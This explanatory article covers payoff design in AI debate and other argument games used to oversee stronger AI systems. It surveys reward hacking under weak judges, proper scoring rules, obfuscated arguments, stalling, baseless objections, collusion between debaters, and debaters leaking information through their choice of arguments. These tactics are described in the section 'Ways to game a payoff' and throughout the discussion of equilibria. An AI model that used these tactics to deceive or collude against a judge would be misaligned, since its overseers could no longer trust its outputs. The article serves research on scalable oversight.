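# Payoff design in AI debate: how argument games reward honesty and how players exploit the rewards

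## How an argument game pays its players

An AI argument game is a method for supervising an AI system whose work is too long or too difficult for its supervisor to check directly. One system, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, and a second, the challenger, looks for faults in it. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, follows the exchange and reaches a verdict. The verdict determines each player's payoff, which is the number the player tries to maximise, whether that is a training reward, a score or a sum of money. The best-known game of this kind is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

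A code review example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how the roles fit together. The proposer submits a large change to a program, and the challenger reviews it. The challenger claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The challenger then picks one step, a call to an outside library, and claims that the library behaves differently. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the production system runs another version. The method is attractive because the judge now only has to look up a version number, and nobody had to read and understand the whole change.

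### What training does with a payoff

The players in these games are usually language models trained by reinforcement learning. A model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is the only measure of quality that training uses, so if a judge assigns it, training reinforces whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

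At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they report that when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge and no challenger, its reward kept rising while its share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's explanation, in a blog post of the same title, is that convincing such a judge is often easier than solving the problem.

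To illustrate the danger, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and the judge rules correctly 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

| Proposer's answer | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Proposer's average payoff | Challenger's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A proposer earns 0.6 more per game by being right. That difference turns out to matter more than the judge's error rate as such. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning with an unreliable source of reward and found that the direction of learning depends on one quantity, J: the share of right answers that receive the reward minus the share of wrong answers that receive it. Here J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their equation for its change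 over training is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the rewards. With J above zero, wrong answers die out. With J at zero there is no systematic movement, and with J below zero wrong answers take over. So a mediocre judge slows learning down without changing where it ends, provided J stays positive. The researchers corrupted rewards artificially while training a small model to write Python programs, and saw the switch at zero. The equation also stands still at p = 1: a model that never produces a right answer gives training nothing to reinforce.

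The analysis so far takes the judge's error rates as given, but players have an incentive to change them. Suppose the proposer discovers a style of wrong answer that the judge accepts half the time. The proposer's advantage from being right falls to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Suppose the challenger also discovers false objections that persuade the judge to reject half of the right answers. The judge is now correct 50% of the time in both rows of the table. Right and wrong answers each earn 0.5, so the payoff no longer gives the proposer an incentive to be right.

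A single accuracy figure can hide this. If 80% of a proposer's answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is also 80% accurate, yet J is zero. Even a good J is an average. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines software tests that accepted too many programs but still, on the whole, separated right from wrong. As the theory predicts, training did not make wrong programs more common. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable subset of tasks.

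### Equilibria and guarantees

In the table above, the two payoffs always add up to 1, which makes the contest a constant-sum game. Subtracting half a point from each player's payoff leaves the winner with +½ and the loser with −½. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the zero-sum form, in which the proposer receives a number V between −1 and 1 and the challenger receives −V. Kenton and colleagues use the constant-sum form. They sample the judge eight times and give the proposer the fraction r of votes in its favour and the challenger 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the challenger 0.25. The two forms give players the same incentives, because adding a fixed amount to a player's payoff never changes which of its strategies earns more. In either form, the players cannot both profit from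 a secret deal if the payoff is all they care about.

The usual prediction is that two such players will reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Correct code and an honest review form an equilibrium if the programmer could not earn more by leaving in a bug and the reviewer could not earn more by inventing one. An equilibrium can also be bad. If the judge approves every change, sloppy code and a silent reviewer form an equilibrium too, because neither player can earn more by acting differently.

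A stronger goal is to make honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does. If the judge ignored all the arguments and ran a complete set of tests, writing correct code would be dominant, since no objection could change the verdict. Argument games are meant for cases without a complete set of tests, so honest play is usually best only under some assumption about the opponent.

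One such assumption concerns who moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that serves it best given that the other player will respond with its own best reply. For example, a programmer who commits to testing only the common cases should expect the reviewer to check the rare ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the proposer the leader because they construct the challenger by repeatedly playing the proposer against itself, which they can do only once the proposer's strategy is fixed. Their conclusions about trained systems also assume a training method that converges to this equilibrium, which a proof about the game cannot provide.

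Designers of these games usually try to prove two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest proposer with a correct answer can win, or can earn at least a known amount. Soundness means that an honest challenger can keep a wrong proposer from profiting. If the percentages in the payoff table held against every opponent, completeness would guarantee the honest proposer an average payoff of at least 0.8, and soundness would limit the dishonest proposer's average to at most 0.2. Either guarantee is easy to get alone, since a judge can ensure soundness by rejecting every code change or completeness by approving every one.

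It is difficult to design a game that honest players of realistic ability can win in either role. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game, the honest proposer can win against a challenger with any amount of computing power, while the honest challenger needs computing effort comparable to the proposer's. However, the game is not fully complete. It rejects some correct arguments because they depend so delicately on their parts that it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

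### Paying for stated probabilities

A win-or-lose verdict doesn't show how sure a player was. Some argument games therefore ask players for probabilities and reward them using a scoring rule, a formula that computes a score from the stated probability and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other statement gives a player a higher expected score than stating what it believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower expected score.

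The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. For a single yes-or-no claim one can write it as −(q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1. Take a player who believes that a claim has a 70% chance of being true:

- If it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × −(0.3)² + 0.3 × −(0.7)² = −0.063 − 0.147 = −0.21.
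- If it reports 100%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.30.

Overstating its belief by 0.3 lowers the player's expected score by 0.09, the square of the overstatement. In general, a player whose true belief is p and who reports q has an expected score of −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

Other rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. The zero-one score is 1 if the outcome the player called more likely occurs. The linear score equals the probability the player gave to the outcome that occurs, and it encourages exaggeration, as the last row shows.

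| Payment rule | Expected score for reporting 70% | Expected score for reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Zero-one | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Linear | 0.58 | 0.70 |

If the player also chooses the claim, it can exploit the Brier score alone by giving an answer that is certainly wrong, reporting 0% confidence in it, and collecting the maximum score of 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. An honestly reported answer with probability p of being right then earns p² on average, so the player does best by picking its most probable answer and stating its confidence truthfully. Adding 1 point does not fix the problem for the logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, whose penalties have no limit. Even with the extra point, a fifty-fifty answer earns about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer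 that is certainly wrong.

The combined reward worked when Damani and colleagues used it to train a language model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a copy rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% for the model and 63.0% for the copy.

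When reports are scored against an answer key, a proper scoring rule elicits an honest forecast of the correct answer. In an argument game, the outcome often comes from the judge, so the same rule elicits an honest forecast of the judge's decision. A player who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true but 90% likely to win the judge's approval expects to earn the most by reporting 90%.

### Ways to game a payoff

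Gaming a payoff means doing well by it, or keeping it while serving some other end, through play that does not help the judge reach the truth. The main forms are these:

- A player can mislead the judge, for instance with a confident tone or an invented citation.
- A proposer can hide a flaw by splitting its answer into subclaims, the smaller claims on which it rests, so that both players know one is false but neither can feasibly find it; Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this an obfuscated argument.
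- Either player can stall, filling the exchange with side issues until the rounds run out before the decisive point comes up.
- A challenger can raise baseless objections, and in early runs without a word limit Kenton and colleagues saw challengers win on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques.
- The players can collude to fool the judge, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton think would be easy for systems that are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that they have aims their developers did not intend.
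- A player can pursue a goal that the payoff does not measure, as in the case that Holland, Zhu and Xue describe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), where a debater wins with a correct verdict but selects, among the arguments that would win, those that leak information about an unrelated question.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton allow the challenger to lie, provided that the proposer still learns to answer correctly. They keep only the proposer's first answer once training is over, and they compare the challenger to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. The condition fails if a baseless objection defeats right and wrong answers equally often. If it succeeds 95% of the time, for example, the payoff table gives the proposer 0.05 either way, so the proposer has no incentive to answer correctly.

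## One prize for the winner: the original debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names one winner. Each player tries to maximise its probability of winning, so the payoff is zero-sum. The judge's instructions can be as loose as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The arguing is needed only in training, so afterwards developers can stop the game once the players have given their answers.

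Each player proposes an answer and challenges the other's. Neither has to lie, because both may give the same answer and compete to support it better.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one player can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. A player who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, since Bali has already beaten Alaska. This rule keeps debates short. The players follow a single line of argument, and the judge relies on each of them to have chosen its best one.

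### When lying pays

The design rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose that two players who give the same true answer each win half the time. If one switches to a lie and its opponent refutes it with probability r, the liar wins with probability 1 − r. Lying therefore improves a player's chance of winning only if r is below one half. At r = 0.9, lying cuts that chance from 50% to 10%.

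But training can change r. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest, lose the skill of refuting lies because they no longer encounter any, and then start losing to a player that returns to lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but the researchers found no guarantee that it would.

A single prize also rewards gambling. Suppose a player is slightly behind. If it argues honestly, it will certainly lose by a little, which a judge might score as −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. If it makes a wild accusation, it has a 20% chance of a narrow win, scored +0.1, and an 80% chance of a complete defeat, scored −1. The accusation is the better choice if only winning counts. If the player's reward is the score itself, the accusation averages −0.78 and the honest argument is better. Irving and colleagues suggest graded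 scores for this reason, although the judge must then give a finer verdict. They kept the payoff zero-sum because if both players could be rewarded for seeming honest, they could agree on the same lie.

### How a limited judge can settle a very large question

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve problems in the class P alone. If a player supplies a solution for the judge to check, the two can solve problems in the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku that are hard to solve but easy to check.

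An opponent extends the range further. The judge can now settle whether the first player has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each additional turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀):

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the players' statements, and H is the judge's verdict. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

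Suppose the players are debating how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 15. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the proposer says seven. The proposer must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the challenger picks which half to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count, lower half | Proposer's count, upper half | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 (correct) | 3 (should be 2) | 8–15 |
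| 8–15 | 1 (correct) | 2 (should be 1) | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 (correct) | 1 (should be 0) | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 (correct) | 1 (should be 0) | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the win to the challenger. Even if the proposer had put the extra prime elsewhere, one of its two half-counts would have been wrong, as long as they added up to its total. If it had said six and counted correctly throughout, the challenger would have found no false count to attack, and the proposer would have won. A proposer facing a perfect challenger can therefore win only by telling the truth.

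For numbers of up to 400 binary digits, the players need about 400 rounds. The judge does some arithmetic in each round and tests one number at the end. The challenger's task is much harder because it must know which half is wrong. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2²⁰⁰ steps. Their theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes both players have unlimited computing power, and they present it only as an analogy for what trained systems might do.

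The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a yes-or-no question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer. Here too, the players have unlimited computing power. One player writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that gate's number, its output and its two inputs, which takes about log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

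### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six random non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels to the judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time without a debate, and the honest player won 85.2% of debates.

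Part of the improvement came from an easier task, since the judge compared two digits instead of ten. But the researchers also let the liar try all nine false digits on each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance and could adapt its story during the game, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

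The players were search programs, so the experiment did not test whether training leads to honesty. They also couldn't lie about a pixel, only choose which pixels to show.

### When the most persuasive answer is right

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this kind of selective honesty mathematically. In their general model, chance determines the state of the world, and both players see it. They choose answers simultaneously and then argue in turn. The judge performs one experiment, such as looking up a fact, and assigns payoffs between −1 and 1 that sum to zero. The answer of the player with the higher payoff becomes the outcome. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the outcome is exactly right whenever both players play optimally.

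They work out the consequences in a simplified version called feature debate. The world is a list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each player reveals N features, always truthfully. The judge starts with correct expectations about the world and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores the fact that the players chose what to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is f̂ and the players answered a₁ and a₂, player 1 receives

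u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and player 2 receives the negative of that. With a final estimate of 0.7 and answers of 0.8 and 0.3, player 1 gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The formula pays for being close to the judge's estimate, so a player profits from accuracy only if the debate brings that estimate close to the truth.

Feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most N features, because either player can then reveal all of them alone. If the answer depends on even one more feature, debate is no longer guaranteed to promote truth. The worst-case error is then 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error is ½.

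Some questions put the honest player at a disadvantage. Suppose a machine is safe only if ten parts all work, the judge expects each part to work with probability one half, and each player may reveal five features. All ten parts do work, but the honest player can reveal only five of them. If its opponent talks about something else, the judge's estimate ends at 1/32, or about 3%. A player who truthfully answers 100% against an opponent who answers 3% receives −0.97, so the best strategy for both players is to give the wrong answer.

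A player can also benefit from keeping the judge confused. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of switches are on, when all of them are on but the judge expects nearly all to be off. Each revealed switch reverses the judge's answer, because the judge is confident that no more will turn out to be on. Whoever speaks last can therefore decide the verdict, unless a player has enough turns to reveal every switch.

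A dishonest player can stall by raising objections that take more turns to answer than to raise. It might reveal that a laboratory mislabelled its samples, which reduces the judge's confidence in the results to zero. The honest player must then use a turn to show that the laboratory corrected the labels. If an objection takes five turns to answer, the dishonest player uses up five of its opponent's turns with one of its own. Once the honest player runs out of turns, the judge is left with a false impression.

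Kovařík and Carey propose treating a result that depends on who speaks last as a warning sign of such failures. If reversing the order moves the judge's final estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, every answer in that interval is optimal, so some optimal answer must be wrong by at least 0.2. This test detects the failure in the switches example but not in the machine example, where the estimate is 3% in either order.

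Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. The strengths of the arguments, measured in log-odds, then add up, their order makes no difference, and each player does best by presenting its strongest evidence. A time limit can still distort the result. Suppose one side has a single argument of strength 3 and the other has ten of strength 1. If the judge starts undecided and hears at most two arguments from each side, the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the judge thinks the first side is 73% likely to be right. With all the evidence, the total would be 3 − 10 = −7 and the probability about 0.1%.

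Debates can also be short if most features hardly matter. Kovařík and Carey consider arguments that each reveal one binary digit of a feature, and assume that the i-th feature can account for at most a 1/2ⁱ share of the variation in the answer. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^√N (rounding √N down), where L is the most the answer can vary between worlds. With 25 rounds, the error is at most L/32.

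Feature debate leaves out the kind of claim that made the prime-counting game efficient. In that game, the proposer committed to totals that the judge could not check, and the challenger broke them down. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to the success of debate. But a proposer can also choose claims that its opponent cannot break down.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, judged by people who knew less physics. The players found many ways to win dishonestly, and the researchers changed the rules in response. Two of the changes concerned the payoff. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest player says 99.99%, a prize for the better forecast goes to the dishonest player 98% of the time. The researchers replaced the prize with a logarithmic score, under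 which the honest player leads by about 0.09 points on average, because the dishonest player loses heavily in the other 2% of cases. They also deducted a small part of a player's score for choosing which point to pursue, since a dishonest player could otherwise keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses a large composite number, a product of smaller numbers. A primality test can quickly show that such a number is composite without revealing any of its factors, and finding the factors can take far more computing power than the players have. A proposer defending the false claim that the number is prime can split the claim into two subclaims, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X.

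In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their 2026 paper on obfuscation, the proposer divides the possible factors into several intervals and makes a subclaim for each one that it contains no factor. For simplicity, let the intervals cover the range from 2 to the square root of the number. If the number is a product of two different primes, this range contains exactly one factor, so exactly one subclaim is false. Both players can run the primality test, so they know that a subclaim is false, but neither knows which one, and the challenger has to guess. The proposer then divides the chosen interval into smaller ones, and the challenger guesses again, until the range is small enough for the judge to check.

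With ten intervals and three rounds of division, the challenger finds the factor once in 1,000 games. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the proposer's average payoffs are as follows.

| Proposer's claim | Challenger can find the flaw | Challenger has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.999 |
| Advantage of being right | 1 | 0.001 |

The right-hand column provides almost no training signal, even though the judge judged everything it checked correctly. For numbers of the size used in cryptography, the advantage is effectively zero.

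The challenger can tell the judge that one of the intervals must contain a factor. But a dishonest challenger can make the same kind of claim about a long, correct argument, saying they know it contains a mistake but not where. If the judge believes every such claim, correct proposers lose too, which gives up completeness. If it believes none, wrong proposers win, which gives up soundness.

An honest player could answer the prime-number trick by explaining that factoring is known to be hard and that a failure to find factors proves little, so Barnes and Christiano do not expect the trick itself to fool a judge. But they worry that a player can construct similar arguments about ordinary subjects. To defend a false claim F, the player picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise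 the first is. The player can divide each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of them false, and an honest challenger can say only that each has a 0.1% chance of being false.

They built such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments looked no simpler. Two of them had around 30 subclaims each with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a subclaim to side with the honest player. But this evidence was informal. According to a reply to a reader's question below the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

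The PSPACE theorem does not apply here, because it assumes a challenger that could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest player has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only claims that the player can verify with that power.

### Writing the whole argument out

A proposer can no longer hide behind hard subclaims if it has to write down every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, built a game on this principle:

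1. The proposer writes out the complete computation that leads to its answer, including its predictions of what a human would say wherever the computation calls for human judgement.
2. The challenger points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question. If the step is right the proposer wins, and otherwise the challenger does.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the lines it depends on. The challenger can find that step by doing the computation itself and comparing the results. For a computation of T steps, each honest player needs time proportional to about T log T, which is little more than it takes to solve the problem. Unlimited computing power does not help a dishonest opponent. The game is called "doubly efficient" because the honest player and the judge both have a manageable amount of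 work.

The prime-number trick fails in this game. The proposer would have to write out around 10³⁰⁸ divisions to show by trial division that a 2,048-bit number has no factors. Any argument short enough to write down would contain an error that the challenger could find.

Human judgement is noisy, which gives a proposer another way to cheat. Irving and colleagues had noticed that in a long process with random steps, a dishonest player could choose the outcome of each step so that every step looks plausible but the overall result is extremely improbable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prevent this by having the proposer state a probability at each step. Both players then contribute a random number, and the sum determines the outcome, so neither player controls it. In their example, the proposer reviews research on caffeine and learning, and says that a human has a 75% chance of finding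 a clear methodological flaw in a study. If the challenger objects, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

With noisy judgement, a right proposer who plays honestly wins at least 60% of the time, while a wrong proposer facing an honest challenger wins at most 40%. Each player's expected payoff is its probability of winning, so being right raises the proposer's by at least 0.2. Repeating the game makes the verdict more reliable, and a majority vote over 101 independent games would favour a right proposer about 98% of the time.

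These figures depend on the final answer not being too sensitive to small changes in human judgement. If K measures this sensitivity, the number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. The constants in the proof are so large, however, that even at K = 1 the proof requires about 20 million human answers on the disputed step. It is therefore no guide to how many answers an actual debate would need.

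The proof also covers only random variation in human judgement. If people consistently get a certain question wrong, a proposer can give the popular wrong answer and win, because the same people judge the challenger's objection. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave this problem open. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects to debate more generally because it assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The paper instead develops proofs that need only one player. The objection about ability applies less to doubly-efficient debate, where the honest player can beat a far more powerful liar. However, the honest player must still be able to repeat the whole computation and predict human judgement accurately.

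The main drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the programmer in the code review example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 blog post about the doubly-efficient game, explains why this may be impossible. A trained model may solve a problem through shortcuts it learned from huge amounts of data, and a version of the solution that a human could check might be as long as the data.

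Suppose a model's own solution takes 1,000 steps, and explaining each step to a human takes another 1,000. The full argument has a million steps. If the proposer writes only its own 1,000 steps and then explains the one the challenger disputes, the total falls to 2,000. But the proposer can then fill its solution with steps that neither player knows how to verify, exactly one of them false, and the challenger again has to guess which one is false. A later design keeps the shorter argument and has the challenger state probabilities for the subclaims, so it no longer has to pick out the false one.

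## Points for each successful rebuttal

A single verdict at the end of a debate encourages a losing player to gamble on a lie. Abram Demski's blog post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposed scoring the players after every statement instead, so that each new lie puts points at risk.

The proposer opens with an answer, and the players then take turns. After each turn, the judge looks only at the newest statement and assumes that nobody will rebut it. If it seems to decisively rebut the previous statement, the player who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0. Points add up over the debate, which ends when neither player has more to say, or it may stop at random after any turn.

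In Demski's example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The proposer suggests buying a kitten. The challenger objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The proposer replies that a friend named Sally would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The challenger concedes.

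| Turn | Proposer's total | Challenger's total |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer suggests a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| Challenger objects | −2 | +1 |
| Proposer answers the objection | −1 | −1 |
| Challenger concedes | −1 | −1 |

The proposer finishes a point down even though its suggestion survived. If the challenger had conceded at once, both players would have finished with 0, the most an honest proposer can earn from an honest challenger.

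The scheme assumes that every bad argument, including a bad rebuttal, has a flaw that a player can explain to the judge. Demski adapted this assumption from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome violates a person's values, someone could explain to that person why. Demski wanted a case for debate that did not depend on the "factored cognition" of the title, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones.

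### Why the penalty must exceed the gain

Suppose the challenger makes a false rebuttal, and the proposer always exposes it unless the debate stops first, which happens with probability s. The challenger gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 with probability 1 − s, so its average payoff is

1 − 2(1 − s) = 2s − 1

At s = 0.1 this average is −0.8, so the challenger does better to concede. If the penalty were only 1 point, which would make the game zero-sum, the average would be 1 − (1 − s) = s, or +0.1, and the challenger would gain by lying. At worst, a liar would give back the point it had gained, and sometimes the debate would stop before it had to.

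For a penalty of L points, the challenger's average is 1 − L(1 − s), which is negative only if L is greater than 1/(1 − s). At s = 0.1, any penalty above about 1.11 is enough. A penalty of 2 works as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to stop, but only if the proposer is good at exposing lies. If the proposer exposes only half of them, the challenger's average at s = 0.1 rises to 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = +0.1.

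Because points accumulate, the calculation is the same on the tenth turn as on the second. A player who has already lied and lost 2 points would, on average, lose more by telling another lie to defend the first. If both players make only honest arguments and otherwise concede, neither can gain by switching to lies, so honesty is an equilibrium.

### When an honest rebuttal is worth making

The same penalty can also hurt honest players. Suppose the challenger spots a flaw in the proposer's lie. An honest rebuttal convinces the judge with probability h, but the proposer may answer with a false rebuttal that convinces the judge with probability f. Ignoring the chance of a random stop, the challenger earns h − 2f on average, so it should rebut only if its rebuttal is more than twice as likely to succeed as the proposer's false reply. A player who falsely rebuts a true statement and then faces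 an honest reply earns f − 2h on average.

| Honest rebuttals that convince | False rebuttals that convince | Average payoff for honestly rebutting a lie | Average payoff for falsely rebutting a truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| 80% | 50% | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In the second row, the judge still favours honest rebuttals, but the challenger does better by not rebutting the lie. Demski concludes that lying needs to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. A general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to be more than twice as hard as the hardest true rebuttal.

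These averages assume that the opponent always replies, but whether it does depends on what it expects to happen next. In the second row, a proposer that expects the challenger to expose any further lie would earn −1.1 from a false reply, so it stays quiet and the challenger collects 0.8 for its honest rebuttal. If the proposer expects the challenger to give up, the false reply earns 0.5. A challenger that foresees that reply, and has to choose between an honest rebuttal and silence, will choose silence. Demski hoped that a judge with some ability to recognise lies would first push players towards honesty, which would then reinforce itself. But he acknowledged that where lies are hard to refute, dishonesty can reinforce itself instead.

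### Silence, honest or not

The scheme works worst if players can always find a false rebuttal that convinces the judge. An honest rebuttal then earns 1 − 2(1 − s) on average. At s = 0.1 this is −0.8, the same score that was meant to deter lying, so the proposer can open with a lie and the challenger's best response is to concede.

Demski compares this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by harming the other, although both would do better if neither did. Here a player gains 1 point each time it makes its opponent lose 2. If each player rebuts the other ten times, both end on −10. Unlike prisoners in the standard game, the players take turns and can leave at any time, so a player who distrusts its opponent should resign as early as possible.

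Honest players resign early too, because a challenger has no honest objection to a right answer. A developer who sees a series of one-turn debates can't tell whether the proposer is always right or the challenger is deterred from objecting. Short debates also give the players little practice in refuting false objections. Demski replies that a challenger has a reason to object whenever the proposer plays badly, but that is true only when honest rebuttals are rewarded.

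He presented honesty as one equilibrium among possibly many, and did not claim to know how to train players to reach it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later set a stricter standard, under which a debate game succeeds only if the proposer answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium.

It is also unclear whether language models would concede when they should. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that in debates between different models, the models put their own chance of winning at an average of 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% by the end. Only one side can win, so the average should have been 50%. A player this overconfident would keep arguing long after it should have conceded, though training with a 2-point penalty might correct that. Some experiments forbid debaters to concede, as the instructions did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through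 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

### Kovařík's case for zero-sum payoffs

Demski quotes an earlier blog post in which Vojtěch Kovařík argued that debate works only if the players' interests are completely opposed. In his example, a player notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the player's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

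Suppose the player wins half the time if it says nothing about the fatal flaw. If it points out the flaw, the judge follows the explanation 90% of the time, and the player wins 55% of those debates. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth ½ to each player, pointing out the flaw earns 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 on average, compared with 0.5 for silence. If a confused judge makes both players lose, pointing out the flaw earns only 0.495, so the player does better by hiding it, even though the rule was meant to encourage clear debates.

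Demski agreed that penalising both players for confusion is a mistake, and his rules avoid it by giving an unconvincing statement 0 points. But Kovařík worried more generally that any departure from opposed payoffs would probably force players to choose between exposing flaws and protecting their combined score. Demski's scheme does force this choice. Every successful rebuttal adds 1 point and removes 2, so two players who wanted the highest combined score would never criticise each other.

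When a reader raised the risk of collusion, Demski answered that the reader was imagining training too much like a negotiation between people. He argued that if training rewards each move only for its immediate payoff, players will learn to take the point, just as they would learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He accepted that developers would have to avoid training methods that could teach cooperation, and that a model that developed its own goals might still collude.

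Zero-sum payoffs don't prevent all cooperation either, because players with different beliefs can both expect to gain from the same action. Two enemies may agree that one of them should eat a piece of chocolate if the eater thinks it is safe and the other thinks it is poisoned. Kovařík assumed that the players would be copies of the same system, which would eliminate most such differences in belief.

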